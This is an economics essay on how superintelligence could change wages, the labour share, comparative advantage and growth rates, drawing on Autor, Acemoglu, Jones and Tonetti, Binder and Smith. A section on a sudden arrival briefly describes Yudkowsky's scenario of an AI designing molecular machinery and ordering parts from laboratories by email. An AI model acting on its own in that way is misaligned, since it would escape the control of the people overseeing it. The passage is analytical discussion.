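# What superintelligence would do to the price of labour and human output

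## How labour gets its price, and what superintelligence would change

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds the best humans at essentially all tasks, including working with other agents. If such a system existed and its owners could copy it at will, it could take over every job people now do for a living, and within years the copies might together produce more than the existing economy does. Economists disagree about what would then happen to wages and to the prices of software and other things people make. Some expect most people to earn more than they do today, while others expect wages to fall below what workers need to survive. Much of this disagreement stems from different assumptions about what would stay scarce.

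A translation agency can hire a translator or rent an AI system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word). If a translator produces 2,500 words a day, the model can do the same work at those rates for about 16 cents, or for less than $2 if it writes ten times as much in drafts and checks. If the model's translation is at least as good, the agency has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work.

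So the translator's day looks nearly worthless, but the calculation leaves out two things. The 16 cents is a price that depends on how much computing capacity exists and what else that capacity could be doing. The translator may also have something other than translation to sell.

### Supply, demand and the marginal product

Employers want hours of work, people have a limited number to sell, and the wage, like the price of wheat, settles where the hours offered match the hours wanted. The wage an employer will offer depends on the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more hour of work with everything else in the firm unchanged. In a bakery with two ovens, a fourth baker might add $40 worth of bread an hour and a fifth, waiting for oven space, only $24. At a wage of $30 the bakery hires four. Where many firms compete for the same workers, a firm that pays much less than the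 marginal product loses staff to firms that pay more, and this pushes wages towards the marginal product.

Marginal product doesn't measure how hard the baker works or how much anyone needs bread. Adding a third oven raises the fifth baker's marginal product, while adding many more bakers lowers every baker's. Superintelligence could have both effects at once, because it would add a vast amount of equipment for people to work with and a vast number of new workers.

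The real wage, meaning what an hour's pay can buy, is what matters to the baker. If a wage halves in dollars while prices fall by 90%, the real wage rises fivefold. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) argues that relative prices are the ones that count, in response to technologists who often predict that AI will make everything cheap. Not everything can become cheap relative to everything else. If computers, robots and human labour all get cheaper, other things may become more expensive in hours of work, and he suggests these could be housing, energy and food.

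### Why wages can rise while labour's share falls

The labour share is the fraction of an economy's total income that goes out as pay. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, on official figures cited by Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*. People often read a falling share as a falling wage. The average wage, though, is the labour share multiplied by output per worker:

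w = λ × (Y / L)

where w is the wage, λ the labour share, Y output and L the amount of labour. Imagine an economy of 100 workers in which output rises tenfold, at constant prices, while the labour share drops from 60% to 12%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $10 million | $100 million |
| Labour share | 60% | 12% |
| Total pay | $6 million | $12 million |
| Average pay per worker | $60,000 | $120,000 |
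| Income of capital owners | $4 million | $88 million |

The average wage doubles because output per worker grew tenfold while labour's share of output shrank only fivefold. If the share had fallen to 6%, the wage would not have changed, and at 3% it would have halved. Owners do far better than workers in all three cases.

Autor and Kausik think the United States has experienced a mild version of what the table shows. They estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, automation that lowered the labour share would raise the average wage, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries as a group, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which by their estimate held wage growth back by about 6%. These estimates come from economies in which labour still receives most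 of the income. In their model a labour share of zero means a wage of zero, so at some point as the share falls, further automation must start to cut pay. Historical data give little indication of where that point would be in an economy run by machines. The finding that wages rise as the labour share falls also assumes competition, and they expect wages to fall if the share falls because firms have gained market power.

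How far wages and the labour share diverge depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the rent on machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ is about 0.5; if they use 20% more, it is about 2. The two inputs count as complements when σ is below 1 and as substitutes when it is above 1. In the studies that Autor and Kausik collect, most estimates for labour and capital as a whole lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

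*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which more AI lowers the labour share whenever σ between AI and labour exceeds 1, but lowers the wage only when σ exceeds 1/α, where α is the share of income going to ordinary physical capital. If α is a third, the wage threshold is 3, so when σ is between 1 and 3, more AI raises the wage but lowers the labour share. A machine that can replace a worker one for one is a perfect substitute, with an infinite σ, so in this model adding such machines cuts the wage, at least while the stock of other equipment stays the same.

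### Why earlier machines raised wages

Agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. Machines caused most of that decline, yet work did not run out and pay rose enormously. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) explains this by the tasks that machines left to people. Most production combines many inputs, and when one becomes cheap and plentiful, those still scarce become more valuable.

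He illustrates this with Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product is good only if every step in making it succeeds. Suppose there are two steps, one done by a machine and one by a worker. If the machine step works half the time, a worker who raises her own success rate from 80% to 90% adds five good units in every hundred. If the machine step works 99% of the time, the same improvement adds nearly ten, so the better machine nearly doubles the value of her skill.

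Cash machines are the standard example. Their number in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet total teller employment edged up from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Between 1988 and 2004 the average branch shed over a third of its tellers. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40% more of them in cities. Tellers also moved from counting notes to selling loans and credit cards. Autor warns against generalising from this. Tellers became a smaller share of all jobs, and a labourer who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see his wage fall.

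Complementarity also explains only part of the record. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, divide the effect of technology on the demand for labour into three parts:

- Displacement: machines take over tasks that people used to do, which always lowers labour's share of what the industry produces.
- Productivity: goods get cheaper to make, output grows, and demand rises for the work machines have not taken.
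- Reinstatement: technology creates new tasks in which people have the edge, as when railways and factories needed engineers, machinists and conductors.

On this account, wages kept pace with output over the long run because new tasks kept arriving. About half of American employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But new tasks need not make up for the work that machines take over. A machine only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces adds little to output, so total demand for labour can fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that in the United States, displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed over the three decades before their paper.

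### What changes when a machine can do every task

Both of the forces that raised pay depend on there being some valuable work that machines cannot do. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) uses this condition to distinguish earlier waves of mechanisation from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people can do. Earlier waves left large areas of work to people or opened new ones, whereas AGI might leave very little. New tasks would still appear, but machines could do those as well.

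Definitions of AGI differ in ways that matter for wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats AGI as a method for turning computing capacity (compute) into every kind of useful work, including physical work. Korinek defines it by intellectual tasks and separately assumes that capable robots follow soon after. Superintelligence goes further than either definition. If AI only matched people, an hour of human work would be as useful as an hour of machine work. A system that outperformed the best people at everything, including coordination, would also take away people's fallback jobs as supervisors, negotiators and go-betweens.

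In the O-ring model, a worker who is less reliable than the machines can then lower the firm's profit. If a person who succeeds 90% of the time does one step in a chain of machine steps that almost never fail, about a tenth of the chain's output is wasted. If that waste costs more than running one more machine, the firm does better without the person, even at a wage of zero.

The other new element is that AI workers can be copied. The compute they run on is a form of capital, the produced equipment (robots included) that firms use in production, and investment can expand it. An input that investment cannot readily expand, such as land, is called a fixed factor. Labour has behaved much more like land than like machinery, since a surgeon takes some thirty years to produce and more money cannot greatly shorten that. Korinek attributes today's wages to this scarcity of labour since the Industrial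 Revolution. A trained AI system, by contrast, can run on as many chips as its owner can get. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by Jason Li of the research group Epoch AI that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models. Working nonstop, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The estimate is for present-day AI, which cannot yet do everything an employee does. But Stewart also reports an Epoch estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year.

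Even AGI would not automate everything at once. In Restrepo's model, AGI makes it feasible for machines to do all work, but whether a job is worth the compute depends on what else the compute could do. Cost and slow adoption would also hold back automation.

### Wages, income and welfare

Besides wages, people receive dividends, interest and rent from what they own, and transfers from the state, such as pensions and benefits. In the example above, a worker who owned a hundredth of the economy's capital would go from $100,000 a year to $1 million, of which only $120,000 is pay. If her wage fell to zero, she would still receive $880,000. A worker who owned no capital would then have no income unless the state supported her. Autor observes that in simple economic models automation cannot impoverish workers, because they presumably also own the capital. In practice, ownership is very uneven.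 Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund, as an example of one way to spread income that does not come from labour.

Welfare, or how well a person's life goes, is broader again, and includes leisure, health, security and whatever people get from work besides money. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Few people live that way, which suggests that wants have grown along with pay. If wages collapsed, incomes could therefore rise or fall, and in either case welfare might move differently.

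### Where AI stands, and the rival answers

By late 2026 AI could solve open research problems but still fell short at ordinary office work. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, on a looser definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models their organisation's own work, and the best met 65% of the standard for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models did not reach the full standard either. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) reports that the best system's rate of acceptable work on a set of real freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in the eight months to July. *What work can robots do?* (Anthropic, 2026) finds that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly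 in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks.

There are four views on what would happen to pay if machines could do the tasks that still require people. The first is that comparative advantage would keep people in well-paid work, because compute has an opportunity cost (the value of what it would have produced in its best other use) and its owners would therefore leave some jobs to people. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses this argument in terms of humans trading with ants. Restrepo concludes instead that wages would settle at or below the value of the compute needed to replace the worker. In his model, average pay is higher than before AGI even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. A bleaker view is that machines would multiply until wages no longer covered what a person needs to live,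 with land and energy going to whoever could use them more productively. The fourth view is that people would still pay extra for some things because a human made or did them.

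## How machine output could outgrow the existing economy

All four answers assume that machines will eventually do much of the world's work. No large part of the economy runs without people yet, so how soon any of the answers could come true depends on how fast AI systems and robots can multiply.

The case for very fast growth starts from the scarcity of labour. A firm that builds a second factory today has to find people to staff it. If AI could run robots as well as do the engineers' and managers' jobs, the first factory could make the staff for the second. The steps are:

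1. AI systems take over design, planning and research, including research on AI.
2. They also control robots, which take over construction, machining and assembly.
3. The owners spend the proceeds on more chips, robots, power stations and factories.
4. The new chips run more AI workers and the new robots do more physical work, so the next round of investment is larger.

This loop combines two older ideas. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson concluded that if computers could run copies of skilled workers no smarter than people, the world economy would double within months. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguishes the two ideas because Hanson's result requires only copying, not superintelligence.

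### A sector that doubles every year

Suppose that machines working without people produce 1% of world output, that this machine sector doubles every year, and that everything else grows by 3% a year. With world output at the start set to 100:

| Year | Machine sector | Everything else | Machine share | Growth of the total in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 102 | 2% | 4% |
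| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 22% | 15% |
| 7 | 128 | 122 | 51% | 37% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 133 | 89% | 80% |

For the first two years, total output grows by only 4 to 5%, which a government statistician might attribute to a good business cycle. The machine sector overtakes the rest of the economy after about seven years.

The starting size matters less than the doubling time. A sector that began at 0.1% instead of 1% would need only three and a half more years to catch up. If machine output doubled every two years, a sector that started at 1% would take over fourteen years.

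The table counts output at constant prices, but prices could fall as output grows. If the sector makes twice as many robots and sells them at half the price, its sales do not grow. A machine sector could therefore outgrow the rest of the economy in tonnes and kilowatt-hours long before it did so in dollars.

### How quickly robots and factories could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity, ore and machining goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann uses such data to calculate how fast the industries could expand together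 if they reinvested their output. If factories, mines and power stations can replace what wears out and also build as much new capacity as they already have within a year, the stock doubles in a year.

That is roughly what Binder finds once robots and chips replace human workers. Even with construction delays included, the doubling time is well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output, and gave the rest to people, would double every 20 months. The present economy grows far more slowly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment, and extra factories would stand idle without more workers.

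Machine output could outgrow the existing economy even if robots were not especially cheap. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks, and that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference to the growth rate.

For this growth to happen, machines must be able to make everything that goes into machines without human labour, and raw inputs must not run short. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so ores could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would push the doubling time closer to two years than one. In an interview about the work, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he still expects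 the economy to double roughly every year, even under heavy regulation.

The tables can't show that the first condition holds, because they describe industries staffed by people. Binder assumes that AI and robots could fill every job in them. Anthropic found that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of American job tasks, which gives an idea of how far automation still has to go. Binder's figure is best read as an estimate of how fast an automated industry would grow once it existed.

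Getting to that point takes longer. Binder also modelled the build-up from today's economy, using a coarser table of 71 sectors, and found that total production would need several years to double. In this model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Meanwhile, investors compete for machine tools and building workers, physical goods get more expensive, and more people may go into factory work, so the start of an industrial explosion could look like a boom to manual workers.

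### The weak-links objection

Many economists doubt that growth could accelerate so much. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to the idea that a few slow steps can hold back everything else.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give this idea its fullest form. In their model, producing anything takes many tasks, and either machines or people do each one, whichever costs less. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, so a vast amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. (This σ is between tasks, not between labour and capital as a whole.) Every task is then a weak link, much as in Kremer's O-ring model. If output of some tasks became infinite and nothing else changed, total output would rise by the factor

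(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of total costs that those tasks account for at the outset. When σ is 0.5 the exponent is 1. If s is 90%, the factor is 1/0.1, or ten. Unlimited output in nine-tenths of the economy makes the whole only ten times larger.

If a job takes ten hours and machines cut nine of them to nothing, one hour remains, so ten jobs fit into the time that one used to take. Faster machines cannot raise output beyond that tenfold limit. By the same formula, a tenfold increase in the output of the automated tasks multiplies total output by 5.3, a hundredfold increase by 9.2 and a thousandfold increase by 9.9.

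The 90% is a share of costs, not of the number of tasks. If machines took over nine in ten tasks but those tasks made up only half the cost, output would just double.

The answer is very sensitive to σ, as the formula shows when worked for other values:

| Share of costs with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
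| One third (half of all pay) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti use the first two rows to show how little perfect automation might add to output. Software makes up around 2% of American output, so infinitely productive programming would add about 2% at most, unless tasks are easier to substitute than they assume. The one-third row represents all cognitive work, and at their preferred σ of 0.3 automating it adds less than a fifth. But when automated tasks account for 90% of costs, moving σ from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the ceiling on output a hundredfold. They check their historical results for σ between 0.1 and 0.5, and any estimate from past data describes an economy in which people still did much of the work.

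Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no more tasks had passed to machines after 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Growth came from giving machines more tasks, because making them better at the old ones soon stopped helping. But the calculation depends on when each task was automated, which they estimated using ChatGPT's research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines' and people's annual rates of improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

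They then use the model to project growth, allowing automation to speed up research as well as production. If machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of private business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they all improve as fast as machines in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, predicts at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects machines to take over tasks sooner than they do even in the fast scenario.

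### Why more intelligence might add little

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Kording and Marinescu argue that the bottleneck is in the physical world. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers work that could be done remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that needs a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take.

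The two sectors are complements. A meal needs a cook as well as a recipe, and no one has yet found a recipe that makes dinner dramatically more enjoyable than the good ones people already have. A smarter controller can speed up a car plant and reduce scrap until its presses reach their mechanical limits. AI could write better teaching materials, but a teacher still has to hold the children's attention.

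Suppose the intelligence and physical sectors each account for half of costs, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. If the physical sector stays fixed, ten times as much intelligence multiplies output by 1.8, and no amount of intelligence can more than double it. The return on extra intelligence shrinks towards zero, which Kording and Marinescu call saturation.

Their evidence is that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, that each additional researcher contributes less to science and growth, and that the collapse in the cost of computing brought only moderate growth. The first two findings are about people, whose abilities span a narrow range compared with what superintelligence implies. The third is more relevant to AI, but it comes from decades when computers could do few intelligence tasks without a person operating them.

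Saturation also affects pay. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into physical ones. In the baseline simulation, wages first rise because cheap intelligence makes everyone's output more valuable, then fall as workers crowd into the physical sector. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout the transition and then level off.

### When machines take over the last tasks

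Both limits depend on something staying scarce. In the Jones and Tonetti formula, the ceiling rises without bound as s approaches 100%. Once machines can do every task, output depends only on the number and quality of machines, and reinvestment compounds as it does in Binder's tables. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth runs away and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. In that case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

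In the model, pay also depends on whether people remain essential to some of the work. If they do, capital's share of income falls towards zero, because the machines' work becomes so plentiful that it is worth almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people doing the rest. The weak links that hold back growth therefore also keep labour valuable. If machines can do everything, capital's share rises to 100%.

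Early growth figures would not show whether the economy had permanent weak links. In the slower scenario, the paths with and without them are indistinguishable for 75 years.

By definition, superintelligence would remove any bottleneck that comes from a lack of skill. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) illustrates the work left to humans with matrix inversion, which a computer can do instantly but only after a person decides which matrix to invert. That describes present software well enough, but a system better than the best people at research would also choose the matrix. The bottlenecks that could remain are tasks that buyers or the law reserve for humans. Binder thinks these would make some services expensive without slowing the production of steel or robots, because a machine economy doesn't need services such as babysitting.

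He also argues that before the last tasks are automated, displaced workers can move into those that remain. If people must still do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 can switch to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. The tenfold limit excludes this movement because it holds the amount of work done on the remaining tasks fixed. In the Jones and Tonetti equations, if people had been doing all the tasks equally well and everyone displaced from 90% of them could do the remaining 10%, output of that tenth would rise tenfold, raising the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold. Many displaced workers would not be able to switch so easily, so the true limit would lie somewhere between the two.

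At one doubling a year, twentyfold growth takes a little over four years. Binder expects engineers or AI to have automated the remaining one in 20 tasks by then. This is a guess about technology. He may be right, but the tasks left until last are likely to be the hardest.

Kording and Marinescu's limit on output rises if the physical side of the economy grows. In the example with two equal sectors, doubling the stock of physical equipment and labour raises the limit from two to four times the original output. Kording and Marinescu assume that robots will keep improving much more slowly than AI, because the cost of bodies and motors does not fall the way the cost of chips does. Binder replies that industrial arms have been precise and strong for half a century and have lacked only intelligent control. The two sides disagree less about what intelligence can do than about how soon it could build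 and run enough machinery. If AI can also do all the physical work, as Restrepo assumes, growth eventually follows the supply of compute.

### A sudden or a gradual arrival

According to Yudkowsky, how quickly superintelligence arrives depends on how much further improvement an AI system gets from using its abilities to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. If every unit of improvement leads to half a unit more, the total gain levels off at 2 units. If it leads to 1.2 units, the twentieth round is about 32 times the size of the first. The length of each round matters as much as the multiplier, since people have some chance to react to a growing process if each round takes a year, but not if it takes a day.

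*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes AI that improves its own software from AI that designs better chips and AI that manufactures more of them. Software has the shortest rounds of improvement, because new software can be in use soon after someone writes it, while a chip factory takes years to build. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also from the research group Forethought, considers the extreme case in which AI that can do all AI research produces dramatically better systems within months on the computers already installed. It identifies two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation could itself take months. It concludes that a software explosion might still happen, because better algorithms have historically reduced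 the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, and so could keep shortening both.

Factories would still lag behind software. After a sudden leap in software, machines could do almost all screen work within months, while robots were still scarce and power stations were doubling every four years. Office workers would have little time to retrain and would all be looking for physical work at once, during the investors' construction boom. If the same abilities arrived over twenty years, most of the adjustment could happen through retirement and through young people choosing other trades. Yudkowsky's own fast scenario avoids the lag by supposing that the AI designs molecular machinery and orders the first parts from laboratories by email, which assumes much more advanced technology than Binder does.

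### What the laboratories report

In late 2026, AI companies say AI increasingly helps with their own research, but how much it speeds up the whole process is less clear. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), issued with one of the company's leading models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

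In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gave two seemingly conflicting accounts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors. He said on the laboratory's podcast that it was still some way off, although AI agents now control part of the laboratory's computing capacity and use it to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model (Schock 2026, *Deepmind*). Days later he told the *Financial Times* that it had been a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and in its release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal 2026), he meant that AI now helps researchers design systems, generate training data and find faults, and he did not claim that the process runs by itself.

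The two statements are consistent if the term covers both AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them. The October finding is harder to reconcile with the interview. AI could have sped up many steps while the slowest ones, the laboratory's weak links, still set the overall pace. These might be training runs or decisions by senior staff. Things may also have changed between October and November, but Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements, and four releases in five weeks are better evidence of how launches were scheduled than of how fast research was moving.

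Outside specialists also disagree. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts expected automated research to bring rapid acceleration and others regarded AI as one more software tool.

A direct test from Epoch AI supports the slower view for now. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The models ran their own experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

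## The view that comparative advantage keeps people in well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. However fast machines multiplied, only so many machine hours would be available on any given day, so the owners of AI would use it where it was worth most, and people would do the rest. Smith republished the essay with clarifications in 2026 because many readers had taken it as a promise that good jobs would always exist. He claims only that good jobs are possible, perhaps likely, under certain conditions.

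The argument starts from a textbook example. A venture capitalist types faster than any secretary he could hire, but he hires one anyway, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals. He has an absolute advantage in both jobs, meaning he gets more of either done in an hour than the secretary would, but the secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning the secretary gives up less by doing it.

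For AI, the scarce resource is compute, which people don't need in order to work. Smith supposes that an AI using a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the appointment. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, but only $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the human has nothing else to do. So the human keeps seeing patients, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing so.

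The example works only while engineering stays valuable. The most useful projects get done first, so the value of another hour of engineering falls as more compute goes into it. Once that value drops below $800, the AI should see the patient as well. Smith thinks a richer society would keep finding valuable things for AI to do. He says that if income reached $10 million per person, rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

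### What a person would earn by trading with AI

The theory dates from 1817, when David Ricardo explained in *On Foreign Trade* why a country might import something it could make with less labour itself. In his example, England needs 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes both goods, they use 390 men. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, the same output takes 360.

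The same arithmetic applies to a person and an AI. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or do 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or do one repair. The AI gives up five reports for each repair it does and the person gives up only one, so the person should do repairs and buy reports with what she earns. If AI does some of the repairs too, competition sets the price of a repair at five reports, because at any higher price AI owners would switch from reports to repairs. The person then earns enough to buy five reports an hour, instead of the one she could write herself.

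Measured in reports, she is five times better off, but an AI does 20 repairs in an hour, so her hour is worth only a twentieth of an AI's. Her wage in dollars depends on the cost of renting an AI for an hour. The last column of the table assumes that a day's food costs $10 whatever happens to AI.

| Rent of an AI hour | Price of a report | Price of a repair (her hourly wage) | Reports she can buy with an hour's pay | Work needed to buy a day's food |
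|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $50 | 5 | 12 minutes |
| $100 | $1 | $5 | 5 | 2 hours |
| $1 | 1 cent | 5 cents | 5 | 200 hours |

She gains from trade in every row, but in the last row she earns only 5 cents an hour and can't buy enough food to survive. If AI had also made food a hundred times cheaper, that wage would feed her as well as $5 does in the middle row. Whether she can live on her wage depends on the price of things AI has not made cheap, such as food grown on scarce land.

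*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, by Maxwell Tabarrok, argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and can therefore specialise, trade and become more productive as the AI workforce grows. In the comments, a reader asked whether anyone besides Tabarrok had addressed the objection that comparative advantage guarantees a person work but not enough to eat. The theory alone cannot answer this objection. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* (2026) points out that the theory implies some human labour will stay valuable, but not how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains.

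The person's wage, measured in reports, rises only if AI improves faster at reports than at repairs. If AI could write 1,000 reports an hour but still do only 20 repairs, it would give up 50 reports for each repair, and her wage would rise tenfold. If it became ten times better at both, she would still earn five reports an hour. If it were equally good at both from the start, able to write 100 reports or do 100 repairs an hour, she would gain nothing by trading.

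Rich customers may be willing to pay for Smith's $300 haircut, but they won't have to if a robot will cut their hair for $5. The price can therefore stay high only if AI time is very expensive or robots remain much worse at cutting hair than at their other work.

### Whether AI time would stay expensive

AI time could become cheap because firms can manufacture more of it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the problem as a trilemma. Economists usually accept all three of these principles, he argues, but they cannot all hold once AGI exists:

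- Labour keeps its value as the workforce grows, because more workers find more things to do.
- Manufactured products get cheaper as firms make more of them.
- Economies do not double every year.

AGI would be both a workforce and a product made from chips, electricity and robots. Under the first principle, AI time would stay expensive, and people who competed with it could earn a good living. Under the second, its price would fall towards the cost of making it, which Byrnes guesses would be well under 10 cents an hour, and human wages would fall too. If AI time were worth much more than it cost to make, investors would build more as fast as they could. The economy would then grow explosively, which would contradict the third principle.

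At any moment the price of computing power would depend on whether demand or supply was growing faster. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive until new factories opened, then return to roughly their old price. Demand for computing power, unlike demand for socks, might never stop growing, because AI might keep finding new work for itself. People could then earn good wages for as long as chip factories lagged behind demand. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double in under two years suggests that the lag might not be long.

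Smith answers the objection that compute will become too cheap for his argument to work. He argues that the more AI produces, the richer society becomes and the more it spends on AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising "without limit". He is right that this cost would never reach zero while AI had other useful things to do. But the total value of AI's work can grow greatly while the value of each extra hour falls. If a supplier can provide as many extra hours as customers want for $1 each, nobody will pay $100 for long. People would still have a comparative advantage in some work in that case, but the work would pay 5 cents an hour.

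In a note to the original essay, Smith discusses a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh with a similar result. In the model, wages rise while there are still a few tasks only people can do, then drop suddenly when machines take over the last one. Smith emphasises that wages do not fall to zero, but he describes the outcome as a large partial collapse. That is hard to reconcile with the well-paid jobs in his title unless something keeps compute scarce.

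The cost of a semiconductor factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. Smith infers from this that energy isn't the only bottleneck in building compute. He may be right, but rising factory costs don't show that compute is getting more expensive. Computing became far cheaper while factories became more expensive, because each new generation of factories produced much more powerful chips.

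Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) reports that the cost of running AI at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but it argues that chips are approaching a physical limit. It estimates that density can improve only about 140-fold, because transistor gates today are about 48 nanometres apart and the smallest possible gate is 0.34 nanometres long. But that is a ratio of lengths, and chips are laid out in two dimensions, so the same reasoning would allow density to improve about 20,000-fold. A limit on transistors per chip also does not limit how many chips factories can make. The article also expects demand for compute to grow faster than its price falls. That could keep AI time scarce for a while, though the article accepts that wages would fall if compute became cheap enough.

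Governments could also keep compute scarce on purpose. In his 2026 clarifications, Smith says people would keep good jobs if AI faced some constraint that they did not, such as legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use. Energy worries him more than compute because people need it too. If AI's owners could turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up energy prices until other people could not afford heating or food.

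In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (August 2026), Smith calls this the real danger, rather than AI leaving people with nothing useful to do. He suggests sharing the income from AI or reserving enough natural resources for people. He supports some limits on data centres in the long run but warns that a ban now would cause a slump, because building them is the main source of American growth. New York suspended data centre construction in July, and Texas did so in August.

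*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original essay, objects that he stops making an economic argument once he relies on governments to keep people from starving. The objection is fair, within limits. Voters may well insist on such protection, but Ricardo's theory does not imply that they will.

### A partner large enough to make everything

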